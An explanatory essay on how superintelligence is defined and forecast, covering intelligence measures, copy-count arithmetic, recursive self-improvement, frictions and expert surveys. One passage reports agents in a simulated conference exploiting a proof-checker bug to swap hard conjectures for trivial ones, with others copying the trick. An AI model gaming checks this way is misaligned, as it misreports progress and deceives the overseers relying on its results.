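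Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earned the full reward in the 5-bit environment and none in the others would score about 0.03. A generalist that earned half the available reward in each environment would score about 0.20. The measure favours breadth in this comparison, but a specialist that earned the full reward in only the 2-bit environment would score 0.25 and beat the generalist.

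That result suggests that the worlds with the most weight may have little to do with ours. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong thing to measure in a system meant to be useful in this one. One could restrict the sum to tasks of interest to people now or in the future, but someone would have to choose them. The weights also depend on the programming language used. In theory, switching languages changes each program's length by no more than a fixed amount, but in practice the choice may matter more. Because the measure rates how well an agent learns over its lifetime, it should be applied to a language model's design and training method, not the finished model.

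The measure adds a continuous scale with a maximum. AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and assigns higher probability to simpler ones. It updates those beliefs as it observes, and always picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none can do better on the weighted average. AGI and ASI are then two regions of the same scale, on which human level has no special significance. On this view, they need no exact boundary between them as long as the difference in score is large.

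However, nobody can calculate the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and the weights can't be computed. Finding a weight requires knowing the shortest program that produces an environment, which means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. Researchers can write programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal step in intelligence. The measure can't show when an AI becomes an ASI, because nobody knows the score of a person or of any current model.

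Multiples of human intelligence have no definite meaning without a usable scale. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A thousand times smarter could mean a thousand times the speed, a thousand times the output or a thousandth of the errors, and a machine might achieve any one of these without the others.

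### As much thinking as eight billion people

The most demanding definition in common use requires a superintelligence to surpass all of humanity combined. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described an intelligence explosion leading to systems whose abilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". *Keep the Future Human* uses a similar standard, requiring a superintelligence to outperform "collective human expertise", and Elon Musk has made forecasts about AI that exceeds all humans combined.

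One part of this standard, the amount of thinking, is easy to quantify. Eight billion people awake for 16 hours a day have 128 billion hours of thinking time a day between them. A copy of an AI can run for 24 hours a day. If it thinks *s* times as fast as a person, it supplies 24 × *s* hours of human-equivalent thinking daily, so matching humanity's total takes 128 billion ÷ (24 × *s*) copies. At 100 times human speed, which *Keep the Future Human* uses as a bare minimum for superintelligence, that is about 53 million copies. Counting only eight hours of serious thought per person per day halves the number.

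| Speed of each copy | Copies needed, at 16 human hours a day | Copies needed, at 8 human hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 5.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
| 10 times | 533 million | 267 million |
| 100 times | 53 million | 27 million |
| 1,000 times | 5.3 million | 2.7 million |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about a "country of geniuses", which *Keep the Future Human* takes to mean a million of them. A million copies of an AI running at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 150 million people, just under 2% of humanity. They would have to run more than 5,000 times as fast as a person to match all of humanity.

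Growth in computing could close such a gap quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If all of that growth went into running more copies of the same system, a million copies would become 53 million in about 21 months. Under their more cautious estimate, that the cost of running a given AI falls fourfold each year, the same budget would pay for 53 million copies in just under three years. Both figures are probably too short, because developers would spend much of the new computing power on research or on larger models that cost more to run. Even so, matching the amount of thinking humanity does looks like the easier part of meeting the all-humanity standard.

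### Why the same amount of thinking can be worth less, or more

Much of what humanity achieves depends on a small number of people with rare abilities, so a population of median-level copies could match the world's total thinking time and still lack anyone who could do the hardest work. For the same reason, a stadium of casual chess players voting on each move would probably lose to one grandmaster.

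Running many copies of a system helps most when their attempts are independent and somebody can recognise a good one. If each attempt at a proof has a one in a million chance of success, ten million independent attempts have about a 99.995% chance of producing at least one valid proof, which a computer could pick out. But if the copies all share a blind spot, ten million attempts may be little better than one. And if the task is to choose a country's economic policy, there may be no quick way to tell which of ten million proposals is right.

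Higher speed also shortens reasoning that has to happen in order because each step depends on the last. A copy running at 100 times human speed could get through ten years of such reasoning in about five weeks, while adding a million more copies at human speed might not shorten it at all.

AI copies might also achieve more than the same number of people, because copying an AI copies its memories too. Genewein and colleagues add that copies of the same system could pool what they learn directly, by averaging the adjustments that training makes to each of them. People have to share what they know through speech and writing, which carry less information. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, sees this limit as an advantage because it forces people to form the compact concepts that planning and explanation depend on. Models trained on human writing seem to learn many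 of these concepts, but whether that is enough is an open question.

Humanity also never works as a single team, and most of those 128 billion hours go on driving, cooking, worrying and separate jobs. If the standard is what people actually produce, a well-organised AI workforce could meet it with far fewer copies than the table suggests. If it is what eight billion people *could* produce under ideal coordination, it is much higher and, like Google DeepMind's standard, impossible to test directly.

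### Whether a crowd of AGIs is one superintelligence

The three standards don't rank strictly from easiest to hardest to meet, because the expert-group standard measures how well a system does each task, while the all-humanity standard also measures how much it can do at once. The imagined systems below show where this difference matters.

| Imagined system | Beats the best individual at each task? | Beats a large expert group at each task? | Exceeds all humanity combined? |
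|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, clearly better than the best specialist in every field, at human speed | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Median-level copies with as much thinking time as all humanity | Not individually | Doubtful | It equals humanity in quantity only |
| 30,000 specialist-level copies at ten times human speed | Not individually | About level | No |
| A system that outdoes any research field, but on one problem at a time | Yes | Yes | No |

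If the 30,000 copies coordinate as well as the imagined human experts and never have to wait for a slow experiment, they could do the experts' ten years of work in one year. That would put them right at Google DeepMind's threshold, even though no copy is smarter than an ordinary specialist. Whether and how AI systems will reach superintelligence is a separate question from what counts as superintelligence.

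Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, and they set the threshold for ASI above the abilities of human groups partly to avoid separating individuals from collectives. Bostrom's view is less clear-cut. His 1998 definition excluded companies because they are not intellects, but he wrote in an earlier version of the paper (Bostrom 1997) that a superintelligence could be "a number of interconnected computers". So a system with many parts can qualify if together they form a single intellect.

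Human organisations often fail that test because they think slowly. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, discusses how the retail chain Target stops someone from taking chewing gum. An employee can react as fast as any individual would, but the organisation does no extra problem-solving in that moment. It did that earlier, while developing the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years.

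A collective of AGIs could be much more unified than a company, or no more unified than one. Genewein and colleagues describe one possible future in which huge numbers of nearly identical agents continuously share knowledge and cooperate extremely closely. Such a collective could answer a question using everything that any member knew, so it would be reasonable to call it one superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues also describe a future in which very different AI systems organise themselves through something like a market. That would be closer to an economy, which by Bostrom's reasoning is not an intellect, however much it produces.

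For forecasting and most other practical purposes, what a group of AGIs can produce matters more than whether the group counts as one mind. If 30,000 cooperating AGIs design a new antibiotic in a year, patients benefit just as much either way. The distinction matters more for control, since a single system with one set of aims poses different problems from thousands of competing systems.

### What even a superintelligence could not do

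A superintelligence that met any of these standards would still have limits, and Genewein and colleagues describe several kinds. Physics limits how fast signals can travel, how much information fits into a given space and how little energy a computation can use. Building things takes time, energy and materials. Measurements are never perfectly precise, so some systems stay hard to predict however intelligent the forecaster is.

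Waiting for results is probably the most important limit in everyday research. Unless someone can simulate the human body accurately enough, finding out whether a drug is still safe after five years takes five years. A superintelligence couldn't make long-term side effects appear sooner, but it might choose a better drug to test or find an early warning sign that makes a shorter trial informative.

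Mathematics also imposes limits, some firmer than others. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and no machine will ever get round that. But many supposed limits on how quickly computers can solve problems are only conjectures. One of the best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a certain logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof. Even proven limits often apply only to the worst cases, and an approximate answer may be good enough in practice.

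Genewein and colleagues note that knowing these limits isn't enough to determine whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state.

### "Super Intelligence" in US government documents

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the term "superintelligence" a different use. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), federal agencies are to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

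The order takes its definition of superintelligence from an existing law on AI. The definition covers any machine-based system that can pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This includes programs that suggest films, so by this definition superintelligence has existed for decades.

The executive order changes the term US agencies use for AI, but existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are unless the government or Congress amends them, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order also tells the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that he had 60 days to draft it, but only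 Congress can write a new definition into statute.

Others have refused to follow. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a leading language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Federal agencies mix the terms. Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, while six of the twelve projects it listed still had "AI" in their names. Researchers and companies usually write "superintelligence" as one word, whereas "Super Intelligence" in a federal document from after September 2026 normally means AI of any kind.

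## How long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take

Two forecasters may both expect AGI in 2030, but one may expect superintelligence in 2031 and the other in 2060. Such forecasters often disagree about whether AI that does AI research will greatly speed up its own development. If it does, superintelligence could arrive within a year of AGI; otherwise, it could take as long as ordinary technological progress requires. They may also use different standards for superintelligence, some of which would take much longer to reach than others.

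### The argument for a short gap

The case for a short gap is a more detailed version of Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines. It has four premises:

1. Once an AGI exists, its developer can run many copies of it at high speed.
2. Those copies can do AI research.
3. The better AI that results does the research faster.
4. Further improvements don't become harder to find so quickly that progress slows down anyway.

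The point about copying is the easiest to accept. A company would need years to train twenty times as many human researchers, but Genewein and colleagues think it could run twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by pausing other work on its computers, or within weeks by installing more computers. The main objection is that more copies may not lead to much more progress. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. Each copy also uses computing power that could have run an experiment.

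There is already some evidence that AI can do parts of AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Research also involves deciding what to investigate, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research suits AI because its results are easy to measure. He suggests measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, replies that defining a good measure is most of the work, because a system can learn to score well without getting better at the intended skill.

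Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats. An AI company with a similar flaw in its tests could record rapid progress even if its models were not improving.

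The third premise is that better AI does research faster, but the time experiments take limits the speedup. Suppose a project needs four weeks of thinking and coding and six weeks of waiting for training runs. An AI that thinks and codes ten times as fast shortens the project from 10 weeks to 6.4, making it only about 1.6 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, gets a similar result from a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast if AI made researchers' own work seven times as fast.

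Tadepalli also doubts that the present speedup is anywhere near sevenfold. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times in their own work and about 1.1 times in overall progress, though the true figures are probably somewhat higher. But these figures are for AI that helps people, and AI that replaces them could have a much larger effect. Better AI might also need fewer experiments because it chooses them better.

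### Whether improvements get harder to find too quickly

Research usually gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. The fourth premise therefore depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to offset the harder problems it leaves for the next one.

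A small difference in that race greatly changes the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability, on some suitable scale, takes one year, and superintelligence is ten doublings away.

| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time needed for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 4.5 years |
| The same | 10 years |
| 25% longer | 33 years |

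In the first row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into five years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and popular writers on AI call the point where it becomes infinite the "singularity". No real process gets that far, because something always runs out first. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to level off into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows whether that would happen just above the human level or far beyond it.

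The evidence doesn't settle which row is closest to the truth. In a research note for METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say the most uncertain quantity is how much an increase in AI's abilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. AI might also become very good at research and development without improving as much at other things. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

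Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI progress would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. A weaker loop still adds to each improvement. If it is five times too weak, an improvement of 10% leads to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. Naam also argues that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially growing resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

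In the same essay, published in September 2026, Naam says there is no sign of runaway acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability. That is consistent with Naam's claim, because Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, a new kind of model that people developed. A one-off advance can raise the pace without a feedback loop. METR later estimated that AI assistance accounts for most of a recent speedup at Anthropic, which is more direct evidence of feedback but doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

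People who reject a runaway loop may still expect a fairly short gap. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that AI is helping to improve itself and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but no sudden takeoff. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on the blog Noahpinion, is undecided about an intelligence explosion but thinks AI will look "godlike" by 2040 whether or not one happens.

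The phrase "recursive self-improvement" makes some of this disagreement harder to see. According to the METR note, some people use it for any feedback from AI's abilities to AI progress, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Under the broader definition, a company can truthfully announce that recursive self-improvement has begun even if superintelligence is decades away.

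### What 25 AI researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from leading AI companies and universities. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI would first speed up researchers' coding, then handle parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally carry out whole projects by itself. At that last stage, one professor said, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process.

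The researchers' predictions diverged after that point. They agreed that AI could improve itself recursively but disagreed about when and how fast. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies were. Company researchers see unpublished results, which may make them better informed, but their employers benefit when people believe a breakthrough is near.

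The interviews are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many researchers accept each one. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through referrals and professional contacts. The interviews also took place when AI was much less capable. In four interviews, researchers described a progression from tasks of one or two hours to projects of more than 40 hours. By November 2026, METR's longest time horizon was 27 hours.

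Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research in-house. If that happens, the public might learn about AGI a year late and about superintelligence soon afterwards, and wrongly conclude that the step between them took only a few months.

### How far more computing could go on its own

Superintelligence might arrive without a runaway loop of AI improving itself. Genewein and colleagues describe four paths to it: more computing power and data, new methods, collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. Developers can pursue all four at once, and progress on one can speed up the others.

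Only the first has a long enough record to extrapolate from. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same computing power. Together, these multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten.

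Suppose models stop improving on the day AGI arrives, and its developer can afford to run only 1,000 copies. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the developer could run 10,000 copies after one year and 100 million after five. Instead of 100 million copies, it could run a million, each a hundred times as fast. The next table uses the unrounded figures to show what happens if one or more of the factors stops growing.

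| What stops growing | Annual growth in effective compute | Copies after five years | Time to reach 100 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.25 times | 180 million | 4.8 years |
| Computing power per dollar | 7.5 times | 24 million | 5.7 years |
| Spending on hardware | 4.5 times | 1.8 million | 7.7 years |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3.75 times | 740,000 | 8.7 years |
| Both spending and algorithms | 1.5 times | 7,600 | 28 years |

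The wait grows by a few years at most if one factor stalls, but by more than two decades if spending and algorithmic progress both stall. Both could plausibly stall together, since investors who lost faith in AI might stop paying for new chips and new research. The true growth rate may also be higher. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the number of AIs could grow 25-fold each year, which would produce 100 million copies in about three and a half years.

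The table shows the number of copies but doesn't measure their abilities. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of AGIs, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. But some problems can't be divided into parts that many agents can work on at once. No one knows, either, how well growth in effective compute turns into new abilities in a single model. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth each year brings only steady progress.

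### What could slow each pathway

New methods are the hardest pathway to forecast. A new kind of hardware or training might make AI far more efficient, but developers may not recognise its value until they try it at large scale, which could require rebuilding tools they designed for today's models.

A collective of AIs could avoid some of the problems of human organisations. An AI chief executive, for example, could in effect talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. But large groups still need coordination, and Genewein and colleagues warn that the effort this takes might grow quickly with size. They also note that today's groups of AI agents gain mainly from working in parallel. Human groups also gain a great deal from specialisation, which lets a physicist work on theories while other people grow the food.

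Recursive improvement can take several forms. AI can write better code or design better chips for the next generation. It can produce proofs, tools and data that later models learn from, much as people learn from textbooks. The program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, with no change to its basic design. AI agents can also specialise, which saves resources that can support more specialists.

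Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow these pathways.

| Friction | Pathways it mainly slows | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good training data | More computing and data; recursive improvement through data | Simulations, practice by trial and error, carefully filtered AI output |
| Rising cost of chips, energy and materials | More computing and data; collectives; recursive improvement that needs larger experiments | Income from AI, more efficient hardware and algorithms |
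| Limits of today's neural networks | More computing and data | New methods |
| Research getting harder | New methods; recursive improvement | Many cheap AI researchers |
| Inability to form new concepts (the "abstraction barrier") | More computing and data; recursive improvement | Learning directly from the physical world |
| Lack of tests for superhuman ability | Recursive improvement; more computing and data | Tests that AI writes, open-ended scientific goals |
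| Deliberate slowdown | Any pathway that governments or companies restrict | Competition between companies and between countries |

The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't invent fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model could work out general relativity if it were trained on as much text as today, but with no science later than Newton's predecessors. If they are right, AI would have to develop new concepts by observing the world and testing its ideas there, and recursive self-improvement could go no faster than the experiments. A collective of AIs might still become superhuman through numbers and speed.

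They are less worried about research getting harder. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, whereas the human workforce behind Moore's law took decades to grow that much. However, this argument applies only to the thinking part of research, because having more researchers doesn't make a chip factory faster to build.

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that several of these frictions have a common cause, a shortage of real-world signals that an AI can check. An AI can write endless text about suppliers, but only a delivery shows that a supplier was reliable. They add that long tasks fail easily in unpredictable surroundings. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of six steps in buying a product, it has only a 53% chance of completing them all. Their employer, Alibaba, has an interest in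 the argument because its online marketplaces could supply such signals, but the problem also arises in medicine, teaching and management.

### From superhuman AI research to superhuman everything

The AI Futures Project's forecasts separate two milestones. The first, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is reached when AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Tadepalli, the project assumes in its model that getting from SAR to TED-AI is just another milestone of AI research. If so, superhuman researchers would reach TED-AI quickly, and any sign that AI research is speeding up would also be a sign that superintelligence is near.

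Tadepalli replied in November 2026 that this assumption is the one people with later forecasts dispute. They argue that AI research alone can't provide the data needed to master other fields. METR's evidence about acceleration at Anthropic concerns only AI research, so it should not change their minds. Tadepalli finds this data bottleneck "generally plausible" for tasks with no clear measure of success, but doesn't claim to have settled the question.

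*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) also challenges the "natural inference" that superintelligence across all fields will follow soon after AI research is automated. Reed argues that becoming good at solving a kind of problem requires a supply of such problems, which can come only from slow and expensive experience of the real world.

Patel thinks progress in AI research spreads to other fields because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple coding, and those models then became useful in many other areas. Patel expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. This would produce AI with general abilities like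 a person's, on course to overtake people at everything soon afterwards.

Patel also has an answer on data, based on a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared the training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in models' initial training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial data. AI researchers could do this work without being experts in any other field, so AI that replaced them could presumably do it too.

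That is good evidence about learning from text, but weaker evidence about learning skills that people rarely write down or whose results take years to appear. Suppose an AI is learning which treatment prevents an illness from returning within two years. A better learning method might need the histories of 500 patients instead of 50,000, but if nobody has recorded those histories, the AI must still wait two years to find out what happens to those 500 patients.

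The answer may therefore differ by field. AI gets quick, reliable feedback in mathematics, but not in teaching or diplomacy. Because TED-AI requires AI to match or beat top experts at *virtually all* cognitive tasks, its date depends on the slowest fields. AI could transform software, mathematics and much of science years before it met that definition, so a forecaster who expects a long gap between SAR and TED-AI may still expect major changes during it.

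### How a higher standard lengthens the gap

Tadepalli counts TED-AI as superintelligence, but Genewein and colleagues would not, because they require an ASI to outperform large groups of experts. The length of the gap also depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means AI at the level of top experts in every field, it already counts as TED-AI, so there is no gap by Tadepalli's standard. If AGI means AI at the level of the median human, AI still has to catch up with those experts.

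How long the step takes depends heavily on the standard used for superintelligence. For a rough calculation, suppose the first AGI matches a typical specialist in every field, its developer can run 1,000 copies at human speed, and the model itself never improves. Adding copies can't meet the single-expert standard, because no copy is better than an ordinary specialist. But 30,000 copies at ten times human speed would roughly match Google DeepMind's imagined group of experts, and 5.3 billion copies at human speed would equal humanity's total thinking time.

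| Target | Effective compute grows 10 times a year | It grows 4.5 times (spending on hardware stalls) | It grows 1.5 times (algorithms stall too) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the expert group | 2.5 years | 3.8 years | 14 years |
| Humanity's total thinking time | 6.7 years | 10 years | 38 years |

From the same AGI, the gap to superintelligence ranges from two and a half years to nearly four decades. The calculation leaves out improvements to the model, which would shorten all the estimates, and the difficulty of coordinating so many copies, which would lengthen them. It also assumes that a developer can use computing power to speed up the model as easily as to run more copies.

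This method can't show how long AI would take to meet the "human obsolescence" standard, under which people can no longer improve on a system's work, because that standard has no target number of copies.

### Combining a date for AGI with a gap

Forecasters have estimated the gap between AGI and superintelligence directly in some surveys and in a question on the prediction platform Metaculus. To estimate when superintelligence will arrive, a forecaster has to combine the full probability distributions for the gap and for AGI's arrival, because adding the two medians usually gives the wrong date.

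In this invented example, the forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2028, 20% in 2031 and 40% in 2040. The gap between AGI and superintelligence has a 40% chance of lasting one year, 20% of lasting three years and 40% of lasting twelve. Each cell shows the resulting date for superintelligence and its probability, which is the product of the two chances.

| Arrival of AGI | One-year gap (40%) | Three-year gap (20%) | Twelve-year gap (40%) |
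|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (40%) | 2029: 16% | 2031: 8% | 2040: 16% |
| 2031 (20%) | 2032: 8% | 2034: 4% | 2043: 8% |
| 2040 (40%) | 2041: 16% | 2043: 8% | 2052: 16% |

The median date for superintelligence is 2040, the first year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. Adding the median gap of three years to the median AGI date of 2031 gives only 2034, and the four cells with dates up to 2034 contain just 36% of the probability. The true median is later because the possible delays are much longer than the possible time savings. The earliest case is five years before 2034, and the latest is eighteen years after it.

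Multiplying the chances is correct only if the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and it may well depend on that. If AI research turns out to be easier than expected, AGI will probably come early and the gap will probably be short. In the extreme case, AGI in 2028 always comes with a one-year gap, AGI in 2031 with a three-year gap, and AGI in 2040 with a twelve-year gap. The median for superintelligence is then 2034, so adding the median gap to the median AGI date gives the right answer.

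The gap could also be shorter if AGI arrives late, because far more computing power may be available by then and the developer could immediately run millions of copies. If AGI in 2028 always comes with the twelve-year gap and AGI in 2040 with the one-year gap, the median date for superintelligence is again 2040, but there is no chance of it arriving before 2034 or after 2041. The table gives each of those outcomes a 32% chance.

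## What surveys of AI researchers say

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts about when human-level AI would arrive and how soon superintelligence would follow. The median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040–2050, and the experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. Together, those answers suggest superintelligence by 2070–2080 at the latest, though adding a gap to a median can give the wrong date, and "less than 30 years" could mean anything from one year to twenty-nine.

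Those experts answered about ten years before ChatGPT appeared. Later surveys reached many more researchers but asked about superintelligence only indirectly.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has carried out four times. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents as 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. All respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals.

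The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom used the same phrase for roughly human-level AI, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it more strictly as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. Respondents also had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so their forecasts are conditional on this.

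HLMI is harder to reach than most versions of AGI. "Every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house, so AI could match people at most mental work years before it qualified as HLMI. If "human workers" includes the best worker at each task, HLMI also meets the lowest standard for superintelligence, which is the top level of Google DeepMind's 2023 scale.

The surveys cover a similar milestone, full automation of labour (FAOL), which is reached when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

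| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those last two surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but that doesn't seem to explain the change, because respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the rest.

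Expectations about specific tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both years, and the expected date moved one year earlier on average. For eleven of the tasks, it moved later.

The 2023 forecast is also very spread out. It gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the chance reaches 25% in the early 2030s.

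AI Impacts summarises the 2024 survey in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But on one question, the researchers seem to have become slightly more cautious. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years, or until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In December 2024 the median answer was about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof settled one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Both surveys predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so they are better evidence of what researchers expected then than of what they expect now.

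### Every task, but not every job

Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and 104 years apart in the 2022 survey. Yet the two should arrive at about the same time, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job too.

A difference between the two groups of respondents probably doesn't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, to 1,714 respondents for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, and groups of that size should hold similar views on average. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations.

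One difference is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Perhaps researchers expect a war or some other disaster to delay AI, and only the FAOL question lets them take that into account. For this to explain the gap between the two forecasts, they would have to think major disruption to science before 2047 more likely than not. The FAOL forecast reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so it is probably around 15–20% by 2047. If HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047 without disruption, and FAOL arrives with it, the chance of no disruption can't be higher than about 40%, because 40% of 50% is already 20%. Some researchers may think disruption is that likely, but it would be surprising if the whole field did and no one had noticed.

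Another possibility is that respondents read the questions differently from how Grace and colleagues meant them. The word "occupations" may make them think of physical work, or of the years employers take to adopt a machine. A respondent who imagines the last hospital replacing its last surgeon will give a much later date than one who imagines a laboratory demonstrating a robot that could do the operation. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore adoption, but respondents may forget this during a long questionnaire.

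The order of the questions could also matter. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They probably based their FAOL date on that occupation, whereas respondents answering the HLMI question may have had no particular task in mind.

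Even if the later date comes from more careful thought about specific jobs, the examples that respondents chose are a reason to doubt that it is more trustworthy. The largest group of answers (91) named computer and mathematical occupations as among the last that machines would be able to take over, followed by life, physical and social science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts, media and sport (39). Programming and mathematics have since been among the areas where AI has improved fastest.

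The pooled answers conflict in another way. HLMI requires machines to be better than people at every task, so it can't arrive until machines can do every task that people can. Yet in 2023 the respondents expected HLMI in 24 years and a machine to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in 27. The difference is small, different people answered the two questions, and a respondent might not count a problem no human has solved as a task that human workers do. Still, the difference adds to the impression that many respondents did not think of HLMI as literally covering every task.

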